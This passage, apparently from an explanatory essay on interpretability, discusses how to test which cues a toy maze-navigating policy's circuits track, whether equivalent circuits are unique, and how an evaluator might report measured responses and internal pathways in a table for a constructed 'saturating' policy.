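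Their transfer test, which runs a circuit found in one condition on inputs from another, would give a different result for agent C, because its two pathways are interchangeable only while the cues agree. In a conflict maze, a circuit containing only the floor pathway would send the agent the way the floor points, and one containing only the pill pathway would send it the other way. These circuits therefore track different cues, whereas circuits that behaved the same in every condition would differ only in where the analyst drew the boundary.

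Experiments on small networks trained on logical tasks suggest where to expect many equivalent circuits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* finds significantly more of them in networks with wider hidden layers. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit. Simpler tasks led to a single causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits for it. Méloux and colleagues also found that the number of explanations fell as a network learned more tasks, up to about four. A wide network trained only on the T-maze would therefore probably have many equivalent circuits.

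Researchers have to choose whether "tracks" means that the policy follows a cue when the cues conflict, that the cue alone is enough to produce the behavior, or that the cue gets a share of the credit for it, because testing can't settle the definition. They also have to choose whether to say that the saturating policy's floor signal represents sand or the pill, unless one theory of content becomes accepted.

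### What to report

An evaluator can avoid the choice by reporting what she measured. The table is an example of such a report for the saturating policy. Its response figures are exact because the policy is constructed. A real report based on 1,000 rollouts per setting would add margins of error of about 3 percentage points at 0.5 and half a point at 0.993.

| Item | Saturating policy |
|---|---|
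| Responses at full strength, as the probability of going left | Both cues left, or one left and the other absent: 0.993. Cues in conflict, or both absent: 0.5. Both cues right, or one right and the other absent: 0.007. |
| Responses at half strength | Both cues left: 0.993. One left and the other absent: 0.924. |
| Interaction, as the loss from removing both cues minus the two separate losses | Full strength: 0.493 in probability and 1 in g. Half strength: 0.355 in probability and 0 in g. |
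| Internal pathways found | One channel for each cue. The network adds their signals and clips the sum. With both cues left, disabling one channel leaves the probability at 0.993, and disabling both lowers it to 0.5. No gate found. |
| Range of inputs tested | Pill left, right or absent. Floor sand, grass or plain tiles. Half strength only for cues pointing left. No other maze layouts, wall colours or third cues. |

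Either cue is enough at full strength, and neither prevails when they conflict. When the cues are weak, the policy needs both to be as reliable as it is with one cue at full strength. This summary doesn't name a single variable, but it predicts every response in the table.

A report on the pill-first policy would differ in the responses it lists for conflicting cues and for two half-strength cues. If the network uses a gate, the report's entry for internal pathways would include the gate and the test that revealed it.
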